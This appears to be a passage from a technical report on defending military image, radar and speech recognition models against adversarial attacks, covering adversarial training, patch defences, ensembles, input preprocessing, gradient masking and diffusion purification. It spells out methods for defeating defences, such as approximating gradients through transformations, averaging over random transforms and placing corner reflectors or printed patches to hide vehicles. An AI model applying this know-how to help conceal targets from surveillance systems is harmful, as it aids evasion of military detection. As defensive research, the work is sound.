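With z = 8.5 and R = 46.7, and all errors equally harmful, attacks would have to make up more than 15 per cent of inputs. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, 1.8 per cent is enough. But a drone searching a province for a few launchers may photograph a thousand empty or harmless scenes for each disguised launcher. At that rate, missing the launcher would have to be about 180 times as harmful as an ordinary error. A commander might consider missing a nuclear missile that harmful, but probably not missing a truck.

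### The limits of more computing

If robustness rose steadily with model size and the amount of training data, a rich defender could buy it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters, each on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They fitted curves to the results and used them to choose a better balance of model size and data. Their best model, trained on 300 million artificial images, raised the record by about 3 percentage points to the 73.71 per cent in the table above.

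On the same curves, robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the researchers' own record required, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They concluded that progress would have to come from better training methods and network designs. The exact figure is unreliable because the forecast extends the curves far beyond the measured range, but no model had passed theirs on RobustBench by April 2026.

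Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would correctly label only about 90 per cent of AutoAttack's images. In the rest, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted.

Bartoldson and colleagues warn that attackers could use highly robust networks to mislead people, which is a problem for military systems that rely on analysts to check the model's output. An alteration that deceives an ordinary network usually looks like faint noise to a person, but one computed on a highly robust network may look like a different object. A stolen robust model could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stolen ordinary one, at least for digital attacks. The effect may not survive when the alteration is painted on a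 real object and viewed from a distance or in poor weather.

### Why small changes and patches need different training

Adversarial training protects a model only against alterations similar to those in Δ. A tiny change to every pixel is very different from an adversarial patch, which *PatchGuard* (2020) defines as an attack that can alter pixels by any amount but only within a small area.

Training against changes of 0.008 per pixel does not cover adversarial patches, which change fewer pixels by much larger amounts. The simple linear model described earlier had 10,000 pixels with weights averaging 0.05 in size, and it reported "vehicle" because its total was 3. A patch covering 2 per cent of the image contains 200 pixels. If these start out mid-grey and the attacker turns each one black or white, each changes by 0.5, so the total falls by 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5, and the model no longer reports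 a vehicle.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues warned that defences against small changes might fail against large ones. They cited experiments in which adversarially trained models for reading handwritten digits still made errors when the changes were larger than those used in training. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) offered a set of ready-made patches for testing. Its developers computed each patch against several models at once and found that the patches also worked on other models, including some robust ones.

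The defender can respond by changing Δ, the set of perturbations allowed in training. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained classifiers on patches whose pattern and position they recomputed during training. This takes more computation, because the attack run during training has to search over positions as well as pixel values. When they repeated the attack from different starting positions, they still found positions where a patch deceived the trained model. A defender also has to guess the size and number of patches in advance.

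### What changes for object detectors

A detector gives each of many candidate boxes a confidence score for containing an object, and the software reports only boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.50. An attacker can hide a vehicle by pushing the score of every box around it below the threshold, without making the vehicle look like something else. The defender has to keep the scores of real objects high while still placing the boxes correctly and not reporting objects that are not there.

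Early attempts to apply adversarial training to detectors either reduced accuracy on clean images or needed a lot of training data. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite a 36 per cent fall in clean mAP for the method in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019). Another method, RobustDet, needs a large data set and has to train the detector from scratch. The need for data is a serious obstacle for aerial surveillance, where footage is plentiful but someone must draw and label the boxes by hand for each new camera position. When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on a few hundred labelled images, it was unstable and performed badly in every test.

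Their own method, also called ARMOR, replaces the computed attack with random patches. It starts from a detector that already recognises cars from above, then adapts it to a new site in three phases:

1. The engineers train it on labelled images from the site, with ten copies of each image under simulated changes of light and weather.
2. They black out everything outside the labelled boxes and put a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car.
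3. They mix the original images back in, because a detector that has seen only black backgrounds tends to report any visible area as a car.

Detectors often rely on scenery that happens to accompany cars, which an attacker can exploit. Removing the scenery during training is meant to make the detector rely on the car itself, and adding random patches is meant to make it less dependent on seeing an uncovered roof. Both steps use bounding boxes the defender has already drawn, so they need no extra labelling. In use, the detector receives ordinary images.

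The main experiment used 843 images from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The attacker puts a single pattern on the car's roof. Wang and colleagues designed the patterns to be printable and to work at different angles, sizes and brightness levels. The transfer attack assumes no knowledge of the defence, so they computed the pattern on the original public detector. In the adaptive attack, which they call defence-aware, they computed it on the ARMOR-trained detector.

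Their main measure was the average confidence the detector gives to cars that are present. They also reported average precision, which is high when the detector gives real cars higher confidence than anything else. Both measures run from 0 to 1 here. The table shows what each part of the method contributed.

| Training | Confidence, clean | Confidence, transfer | Confidence, adaptive | Average precision, clean | Average precision, adaptive |
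|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site images only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Plus simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Plus random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Plus black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Blacking out the background provided most of the protection against the adaptive attack, but it also caused many false detections, which the third phase removed. The other defences compared, including patch removal, image compression and adding random noise, kept confidence at only 0.31 to 0.48 under the transfer attack and 0.14 to 0.30 under the adaptive one. ARMOR did better even though its attacker was better informed, since the attacks on the other defences used a pattern computed only on the underlying detector.

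ARMOR's advantage is much smaller when measured by average precision. Under the adaptive attack, average precision was 0.97 for ARMOR and 0.95 for the same detector trained only with simulated weather. The patches had lowered that detector's confidence in the cars to 0.14, but it still ranked nearly all of them above everything else in the picture. Lowering the reporting threshold might therefore have recovered many of the hidden cars with few false alarms. That would probably work less well in a busier scene, where more objects resemble cars, and no single threshold suits both clean and attacked images. Still, much of ARMOR's advantage on this street depends on keeping the threshold at 0.50.

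Average confidence also differs from the attacker's success rate. ARMOR's average of 0.62 has a standard deviation of 0.20, so some cars fell below the threshold. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, which is an assumption, about 27 per cent would fall below it, compared with more than 99 per cent for the detector trained with simulated weather. The attacker's cost per success would then be about 3.6 times as high against ARMOR.

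Wang and colleagues also started the adaptive attack from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch. Average confidence fell to 0.48, just below the threshold. At that level the attacker hides roughly half the cars, and the cost rises by a factor of about 2. The random start worked better because patterns that deceive the original detector are a poor starting point against ARMOR. An attacker who already has such patterns must largely start over, which adds to the development cost D.

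The method also held up under other conditions:

- With 541 images from a drone moving over a car park, confidence was 0.73 under the transfer attack and 0.71 under the adaptive one. Ordinary training gave 0.55 and 0.43.
- On a much smaller detector, suited to a drone's limited hardware, a patch computed on the larger one left confidence at 0.68, compared with 0.55 for ordinary training.
- Patches placed around a parked car instead of on it left confidence at 0.78. Wang and colleagues tested only the transfer version, because an adaptive one would have taken over 600 times as much computing as a roof patch.

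Wang and colleagues then printed the transfer patch and stuck it to the roof of a real car. Average confidence was 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 for the one with ordinary training and 0.75 for ARMOR. To test motion blur safely, they used palm-sized model cars with pull-back motors. ARMOR scored 0.59 under attack, against 0.23 for ordinary training, but it did worse on blurred cars that were not attacked, at 0.65 against 0.95. They suspect that a detector trained to concentrate on the car does worse when the car itself looks unfamiliar.

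The tests with printed patches did not include the adaptive attack, so they only cover attackers who don't know about the defence. They also took place close to the ground. In the drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues, printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet even against models without special training, so ARMOR may add little protection at greater heights. It is most useful for low-flying drones and fixed cameras, where patches work best.

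### Retraining a radar detector

Zhang and colleagues tested corner reflectors against synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A reflector one foot across can return an echo as strong as that expected from a 500-square-metre surface, which is enough to mask nearby objects.

Zhang and colleagues used MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle. Classifiers label its closely cropped images with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so the team used a harder version with the vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes. They trained a standard detector, RetinaNet, to find each vehicle and identify its type, then simulated the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the images.

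| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

The reflector has to be on or near the vehicle to do any harm, and a detector trained on examples can learn to recognise the vehicle around it. This training is simpler than adversarial training because the engineers added one known disturbance instead of computing a worst case. Enough of the vehicle's echo remained visible for the detector to recognise it, at least in simulation.

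Zhang and colleagues retrained and tested the detector on centred reflectors, so their result does not show that it would withstand an opponent who responds. They did not try larger reflectors, but expected that a big enough one, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely. They also left out the effect of radar resolution. An opponent might respond by placing several reflectors close together around a single vehicle. This was the most harmful arrangement when, earlier in their work, they searched every possible position for three reflectors on a few images. They did not report how the retrained detector performed against this arrangement, or on vehicles without reflectors.

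Du and colleagues (2022) and Li and colleagues (2021) attacked MSTAR classifiers by altering the image data digitally, so their studies provide little evidence about how well radar recognition would resist objects placed in the scene.

Retraining reduces the number of times an attack can be used (N in the cost formula), but this matters less for reflectors than for painted patterns because reflectors take almost no development. Suppose, with invented figures, that development (D) costs 5,000 dollars and each use costs 200. Cutting the number of uses from 1,000 to 20 raises the cost per attempt from 205 to 450 dollars, a factor of 2.2. The same cut multiplied the cost of the painted pattern in the earlier example by 15. The defender gains more from the attack's lower success rate, because the attacker then needs bigger or more numerous reflectors, which cost more per use, are harder to move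 and show up more brightly.

### Several models instead of one

An ensemble is a group of models that process the same input and combine their outputs, for instance by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues call ensembles a powerful countermeasure and cite Pang and colleagues (2019). How much an ensemble helps depends on how often an attack deceives each model and whether it deceives them at the same time.

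Suppose that three models decide by majority vote and that their errors are independent. If an attack deceives each model 30 per cent of the time, it deceives at least two of them, and therefore the ensemble, about 22 per cent of the time. But if it deceives each model 80 per cent of the time, it deceives the ensemble about 90 per cent of the time. Majority voting therefore helps the attacker when the models are weak enough that the attack deceives each one more than half the time.

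Errors are seldom independent, because separately trained models share weak points. An attacker can exploit this by computing one pattern against several models, as *ImageNet-Patch* does. To make the members of an ensemble less alike, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining neural networks with older software that detects features chosen by engineers, such as edges and corners, but they cite evidence that digital attacks can mislead this software too. An ensemble raises the development cost D because the attacker has to find a pattern that works on most of its members. It lowers s only to the extent that such patterns are rare. The defender also has to run every model on every image.

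Ensembles can also recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one, scores 95.2 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.7 per cent under attack. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than that of the best single model on RobustBench, and its robust accuracy is 4.0 points lower. It may be the better choice for a defender who expects few attacks.

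Shelved models apply the same idea, but the defender deploys them one at a time and keeps the others in reserve in case someone steals the deployed model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, splitting the data among three models cut accuracy under a black-box attack from 18 per cent to between 10 and 12 per cent. A white-box attack on the single model reduced accuracy to 8 per cent.

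Whether shelving is better depends on q, the probability that the attacker has stolen the deployed model. On these numbers, the single model keeps 18 − 10q per cent on average, and the shelved models keep 10 to 12 per cent whether or not a theft occurs. Shelving is therefore better only if q is above 0.6 to 0.8. Even this assumes that the defender notices the theft at once and that the stolen model gives the attacker no help against its replacement, although the two share a design and were trained on similar images.

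Training every reserve model on all the data would avoid weakening them, but the replacement would then resemble the stolen model even more closely. The thief would be in nearly the same position as the attacker who knew the training data and the design but not the parameters, and who reduced the model's accuracy to 10 per cent.

Replacing a stolen model is meant to stop attacks computed on it from working, so that N falls and the attacker has to pay the development cost D again. In this experiment the attacker could have avoided most of that cost, because attacks computed on one model worked almost as well on another. Replacement would be more useful if the reserve models already resisted transfer attacks.

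## Transforming inputs before the model sees them

Unlike adversarial training, preprocessing leaves the model unchanged and alters its inputs. A program g alters each image or recording x before the model f labels it, so the output is f(g(x)). Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach because altering an input usually disrupts a computed attack more easily than it disrupts the model. Engineers can often add g to an existing model without labelling new data or computing attacks.

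### Compression and smoothing

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, the fine ones most heavily, so the faintest vanish. The result looks almost the same to a person, but the lost detail may include the attacker's alteration. Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, so opposite changes to adjacent pixels cancel out. Bit-depth reduction allows fewer levels of brightness.

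Rounding can leave the average size of an alteration unchanged. Suppose the software merges the 256 levels of brightness into 8 bands, each 32 levels wide, and the attacker brightens every pixel by 8 levels. About three-quarters of the pixels stay in the same band, so their alteration disappears. The rest cross into the next band and jump by 32 levels. The average change is still 8, and in the simple linear model described earlier the total would shift by about as much as it would without rounding. A real network may respond less to the coarser pattern, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can choose which pixels to move into the next band.

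Guo and colleagues (2018) tested cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression on ImageNet photographs, along with two more elaborate transformations. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small pieces of clean images. The best of these defences kept accuracy above 60 per cent under attack. A standard classifier scores 78 per cent on clean versions of these photographs, and a model rarely does better under attack than without one, so the best defences probably reduced clean accuracy by no more than about 18 points.

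Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-evaluated this protection in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and defeated all of it. They reduced the accuracy of the strongest version to zero, using the smallest alteration that Guo and colleagues had considered.

### Gradient masking

The usual attacks use the model's gradient to decide how to change an input. Rounding pixel values makes most of that gradient zero, because a tiny change to a pixel normally doesn't change its rounded value. The attack then stalls, although inputs that fool the model still exist. This is called gradient masking, and a defence that relies on it looks robust in any test that uses the ordinary gradient.

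Athalye and colleagues identified three ways in which a defence can mask its gradient, and found a way round each:

- The transformation has no usable slope, as with rounding. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- The transformation is random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random runs.
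- The defence passes the input through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient no longer has to pass through all of them.

The approximation can be very simple. A transformation that preserves the object must return an image close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the slope of g is roughly 1. The attacker can therefore ignore g in the backward calculation:

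∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors largely average out. For random transformations the attacker uses the mean gradient over k draws, t₁ to tₖ:

(1/k) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

In one of the defences tested, ten draws were enough.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018. The defences' developers claimed, without offering a proof, that all nine withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table shows the defences that transform the input.

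| Transformation | Images | Accuracy claimed under attack (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting and similar methods | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| PixelDefend, an early form of purification | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

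Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values. On a ten-level scale, a brightness of 0.66 switches on the first six. Combining the encoding with adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack to 30 per cent, from 47 per cent for adversarial training alone, because engineers had trained the combined model against attacks that the encoding had already weakened.

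The original tests had mostly used an attacker who ignored the transformation or handled it badly. Some of these defences may still work against such an attacker. Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence, except for the random values drawn in each run. An enemy who has never seen the defender's software knows less, but a defence that depends on this ignorance fails as soon as the enemy learns of the defence.

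There are warning signs that a defence is masking its gradient:

- Single-step attacks work better than repeated ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Random guessing finds alterations that the gradient attack misses.
- Larger alterations do not succeed more often.
- Even an unlimited alteration sometimes fails.

Each of the five signs would be impossible if the gradient attack were working properly. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list is not a complete test, though many researchers came to treat it as one. A defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust because of masking.

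The National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019) records a workshop at which Athalye argued that attacks were outpacing defences. Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland replied that researchers should also report where defences hold, and cited a case in which a model still labelled 55 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. He added that many of the problems might disappear if a trained examiner worked beside the software. His point is fair for faint alterations, which mislead only the model, but an examiner helps little where analysts see only what the model has flagged.

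### From 70 per cent to 6 with random transformations

Random transformations appeal to defenders because the attacker cannot know which one the software will apply. Xie and colleagues (2018) enlarged each image to a random size and placed it at a random position inside a slightly bigger frame. Their settings allow about 12,500 combinations, and they called attacking a large share of them at once "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the method by averaging over a sample of the combinations. They reduced the model's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. That is the right standard for an attack meant to keep a vehicle hidden through many video frames.

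A larger set of transformations might be harder to average over. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* with a system called BaRT. It uses 25 transformations, each of which the team could defeat on its own. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. For every image, BaRT picks up to ten of them and applies them in random order with random settings, so the attacker needs one alteration that works against whichever combination comes up.

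NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, written by members of the team behind the defence, reports that accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell substantially, from 76 to 65 per cent. Under attack, the model scored 16 per cent with five transformations and 36 per cent with ten, while the unprotected network scored zero. The team described the 36 per cent result as a 24-fold improvement on earlier work. Much of that factor reflects a weak baseline, an adversarially trained network that scored only 1.5 per cent.

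Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, re-examined the result. The BaRT team helped with details but could not release its code, so they rebuilt the system and tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Their accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with the original ones. The rebuilt model labelled 88 per cent of clean images correctly. The accuracy left under attack depended on how the attacker handled the transformations when computing the gradient:

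| Treatment of the transformations | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| A small neural network imitates each one, as in the original test | 52 |
| The attacker ignores them | 36 |
| The attacker uses exact slopes where they exist and imitations elsewhere | 25 |

Attacks that used the imitations did worse than attacks without them. One reason is that each pixel in an imitation's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a picture 224 pixels wide moves many pixels much further than that. Engineers had also trained the imitations on untouched images, but the attack fed them images that other transformations had already changed. One inaccurate imitation could make the gradient wrong for the whole chain of transformations.

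Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best possible defence of this type. They took 33 differentiable transformations and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly the software applied each one. The tuned model's accuracy was 89 per cent on clean Imagenette pictures, 71 per cent under the usual averaging attack and 85 per cent under AutoAttack, the standard test for ordinary robust models. The researchers' own attack reduced it to 6 per cent.

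The new attack succeeds mainly because its gradient estimates vary less between random draws. It uses a different loss, gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that carry over between draws, and builds up momentum over steps so that random errors cancel. Changing only the momentum method left accuracy at 23 per cent, and making only the other two changes left it at 51 per cent. The randomness had made effective alterations slower to find but had not removed them.

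The usual attack deceives the tuned model on about 20 per cent of the images it would otherwise label correctly, which suggests that the attacker's cost per success rises by a factor of 4.9. The stronger attack succeeds on 93 per cent of them, which reduces the factor to 1.1. One adversarially trained model had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, 87 per cent, and kept 33 per cent accuracy under attack. Random transformations did better on the small CIFAR-10 images, with 30 per cent accuracy under the new attack, but adversarial training kept 45 to 47 per cent.

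The BaRT team also argued that its defence makes attacks require more computation, which is more relevant to deterring attackers than accuracy figures are. Running all the attacks in its study took almost a year of computing on one NVIDIA DGX machine. The team compared this to cryptography, where a defence only has to make an attack need too much computation to attempt. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning. If two models are equally easy to deceive but attacking one takes ten times as long, they do not count it as more robust.

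Computing time matters to an army, but it is a small, one-off expense. If the machine cost 30 dollars an hour, an invented price, a year of computing would cost about 263,000 dollars. Adding all of that to the development cost in the earlier example of a painted pattern raises the cost per success from 875 to about 1,200 dollars if the pattern lasts for 1,000 uses. If it lasts for only 20, the cost per success a little more than doubles. Both estimates are too high for a single pattern, since the year covered every experiment in the study. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that their attack needed more than a thousand steps to reach full strength, compared with about ten for an ordinary model. The extra computation is a real burden, but a state could bear it.

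Transforming inputs also adds processing time for the defender on every image. BaRT's transformations take a few hundred milliseconds, while video at 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame.

Random transformations probably add even less against physical attacks. At the National Academies workshop, Athalye pointed out that distance, angle and lighting already act as a random transformation between an object and the model. An attacker who knows the range of conditions can average over it, and his group had made a solid object that a classifier mislabelled however they turned it. A pattern designed to work despite a drone's movement therefore already withstands some of the variation that random zooming and rotation would add. Compression has a similar weakness because it removes faint detail, while a patch is large and bold. It gave only weak protection in the car-detection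 tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images, and it is the basis of many image generators. Purification uses a diffusion model to clean an input before an ordinary classifier labels it. The software first adds random noise, which is meant to mask the attacker's alteration but also hides some real detail. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and fills in what a natural image would probably contain. The diffusion model does not need to be trained on attacks, so the defender does not have to predict what the attacker will do.

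The amount of noise is the main choice. After a given number of steps, the image becomes

x' = √(1 − v) · x + √v · noise

where v is the share of the result's variance that comes from noise. On the schedule used by Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, v rises from 0.012 after 30 steps to 0.606 after 300. At 100 steps it is about 0.1. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise is then roughly five times as strong as the largest change the standard CIFAR-10 test allows an attacker. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose up to about 200 steps and then fell as well, because the software had started to erase the object.

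Nie and colleagues made the method prominent with DiffPure in 2022. They claimed 70.64 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, higher than many adversarially trained models. Accuracy on unattacked images was about 90 per cent, roughly 5 points below an ordinary classifier.

Testing such a defence properly is difficult because the image passes through the diffusion network dozens of times. Computing an exact gradient requires storing the intermediate results of every pass, and Lee and Kim found that 40 gigabytes of memory could hold only 20 denoising steps. Nie and colleagues had saved memory by reconstructing the intermediate results with a numerical solver, which introduces errors. Lee and Kim instead removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and computed the gradient through those. They ran 200 attack steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step.

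| Defence | Accuracy under the older attack (%) | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DISCO (not a diffusion method) | 47.2 | 0 |

Against DiffPure, the older attack fools the model on about 17 per cent of the images it classifies correctly when clean, and the better attack fools it on 48 per cent. The defence therefore roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs per success, whereas the older figure implied almost six times as many. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient by a different method and got almost the same result, with accuracy of 45.8 per cent under attack and 90.5 per cent on clean images.

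A weak test can also lead engineers to make a defence worse. GDMP adds guidance, which keeps the purified image close to the input so that it loses less detail. One version of guidance raised accuracy on clean images from 87.7 to 93.8 per cent, and under the older attack it seemed to reduce accuracy very little. Under the better attack, it lowered accuracy from 38.4 to 6.9 per cent, probably because it preserves the attacker's alteration along with the rest of the image.

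Lee and Kim also designed a stronger purifier, which adds and removes noise in eight rounds, using less noise in the early ones, and averages the results of ten complete runs. On CIFAR-10, it achieved 55.8 per cent accuracy under attack and 90.2 per cent on clean images. Adversarially trained models of the same size achieved about 65 per cent under attack. Adding purification to one adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 69 per cent to between 53 and 58.

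Purification achieved its best result on ImageNet. Under an attack limited to 4/255, the new purifier kept 42.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.1 per cent for the best adversarially trained model tested. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 70.7 per cent compared with 63.9 per cent. But Lee and Kim used only 20 attack steps on these larger images instead of 200, so a more persistent attacker might remove the purifier's small advantage under attack.

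Purification may be more useful against an attacker who has no copy of the system. The new purifier kept 89.4 per cent accuracy under the Square attack, in which the attacker only submits inputs and observes the outputs. Lee and Kim did not test an alteration computed on a substitute model with its own purifier, which is the more realistic case for a military system.

Later work has not restored the original claim. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that earlier studies overestimated the gains, and describes the method's spread to audio and three-dimensional scans. None of the re-evaluated purifiers comes near the 73.7 per cent achieved by the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10.

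Purification also puts a far heavier load on the defender's hardware. Lee and Kim's purifier uses 470 denoising steps per run on a CIFAR-10 image, so ten runs take 4,700 passes through the diffusion network before the classifier starts. A ground station could do this for a few suspicious images, but a small drone could not do it for live video. Using fewer steps weakens the defence. When *ADBM* reduced DiffPure from 100 denoising steps to 10, clean accuracy fell to 84.8 per cent and accuracy under attack to 41.0 per cent.

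### Scrambling with a secret key

Unlike the transformations described so far, a keyed transformation can make an image unrecognisable to a person. The defender chooses a fixed secret order for the pixels, trains the model on images rearranged in that order, and rearranges every new image the same way before the model processes it. This changes only the arrangement of the pixels, but convolutional networks depend on that arrangement because they detect patterns among neighbouring pixels.

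Zhang and colleagues tried pixel shuffling on their CIFAR-10 model, which had labelled 73 per cent of clean images correctly. They report that the attacks became much less effective however much the attacker knew about the model, but they give no accuracy under attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by 20 per cent, to about 58 per cent if the fall is relative or 53 per cent if it is in percentage points. They did not test an attacker who could adapt to the shuffling.

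If the key protects the order of the pixels, an attacker only needs to know whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the model's output, because the attacker alters the image before it is scrambled. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels and therefore around 10^2640 possible orders, far too many to guess, but the attacker does not need to know the order.

If engineers train the linear model described earlier on scrambled images, it learns the same weights in a different order, and the complete system treats each original pixel exactly as before. An attack computed on an unscrambled substitute would work just as well. The same holds, on average, for any network whose design ignores which pixels are neighbours. Whatever protection Zhang and colleagues observed must therefore come from forcing a convolutional network to learn something different from the attacker's substitute, which also reduces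 that network's accuracy. An attacker who suspects scrambling could train a substitute on images shuffled with another key, or use a network without convolution. Either should resemble the defender's model more closely, though how much of the attack's strength this would recover is an open question.

Published work on image quilting gives some evidence of how much a secret of this kind helps the defender. Guo and colleagues thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker could not see the random choices made during each run. Athalye and colleagues defeated the defence without seeing those choices, because they knew how the software made them. They acknowledge that quilting might be stronger against an attacker who did not know the exact process. An attacker cannot average over a fixed key by running the defender's software, as they can with quilting's random choices, unless their copy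 of the software contains the key.

If a drone identifies targets on board, it must carry both the model and the key to the pixel shuffling, so an attacker who captures it could obtain both. Shuffling doesn't mask the gradient. Once the attacker knows the order, they can trace the gradient from each shuffled pixel back to its original position, and an ordinary white-box attack works without approximation. The shuffling would then no longer protect the model but would still lower its accuracy on clean images.

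Changing the key is slower than changing a password, because a model trained on one scrambling order does not work with another. The defender has to train a new model for every new key and send it to the fleet. Giving each drone its own key would limit the damage from one capture, but the defender would have to train and test a separate model for each drone. Scrambling on the ground would keep the key out of enemy hands, but the drone would have to transmit its imagery home and could not identify anything by itself. Hardware that erases the key when someone opens it might also help, if it still works after a crash.

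The rule for when a robust model is worth having can also be applied to scrambling. Suppose, generously, that scrambling stops attacks completely, so that the model keeps 58 per cent accuracy on attacked images instead of the 18 per cent left by the black-box attack in the earlier experiment. If an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, scrambling is worthwhile when attacks make up more than about 3.5 per cent of inputs. If the enemy has the key half the time, and scrambling then gives no benefit, the threshold rises to nearly 7 per cent. For a drone that photographs a thousand harmless scenes for each disguised launcher, attacks make up only about 0.1 per cent of inputs, far below both thresholds.

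### Resampling speech

Preprocessing sound raises similar questions. In a speaker-identification test by Zhang and colleagues, which used clips from 100 Mandarin speakers, reducing the sampling rate lowered average accuracy the most, from 82 to 32 per cent, while lowering the volume reduced it the least, to 75 per cent. The attacker in their scenario has to alter the voice before broadcasting it and still be understood by a comrade at the other end.

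The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a digital recording measures the sound. Cutting it by 10 per cent significantly degraded identification, although listeners did not notice the difference.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two remedies. The defender can train one or more models on recordings at many rates, or the software can convert every recording to the lowest rate in use before a single model processes it. The researchers did not report testing either remedy, so the 32 per cent cannot be compared with a figure for a defended system.

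Converting every clip to a common sampling rate would remove the mismatch between the recordings the model learned from and those it receives. It would also discard every frequency above half the new rate. At 8,000 measurements per second, nothing above 4,000 hertz survives, and some of what distinguishes one voice from another lies higher than that. This loss would affect every clip, attacked or not. An attacker could respond by using a rate below the common one, but only as long as the comrade can still follow the message. Setting the common rate near that limit would leave the attacker little room, but it would also reduce accuracy on unattacked clips the most.

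Neither remedy deals with static, which overlaps the frequencies of speech. The attacker could switch to static with almost no effort, and identification would still fall to 56 per cent unless the defender also trained on noisy recordings. Static and low volume occur naturally on radio links, so such training would be useful even without an attacker.

The crude methods are easier to detect than the computed attack. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the main statistical differences between clips, those with static, low volume or a reduced rate formed separate groups. A defender with a large archive of normal traffic could pick them out and pass them to a human listener. The computed attack was much harder to tell from clean speech, but it stopped working when the audio was played into a microphone and sent by radio. In another test using a small radio device, the link added so much static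 that the transcription software failed on both altered and unaltered clips.

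## Finding and masking adversarial patches

Compression and purification alter the whole image, but an adversarial patch occupies only part of it. A defender who finds the patch can blank out that part and leave the rest unchanged. The detector then has to recognise the object from what remains. Some methods search for the patch by its appearance. Others mask one part of the image after another, so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is.

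### A network trained to find patches

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), written with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, presented a method called SAC. A small extra network, the segmenter, marks every pixel as patch or background before the detector runs. It learns from examples to recognize the texture of computed patterns. Engineers first train it on 55,000 images containing ready-made patches, then compute new patches that it fails to mark and train it on those. Nobody has to label the objects in these images, because the software inserts each patch and its position is therefore already known.

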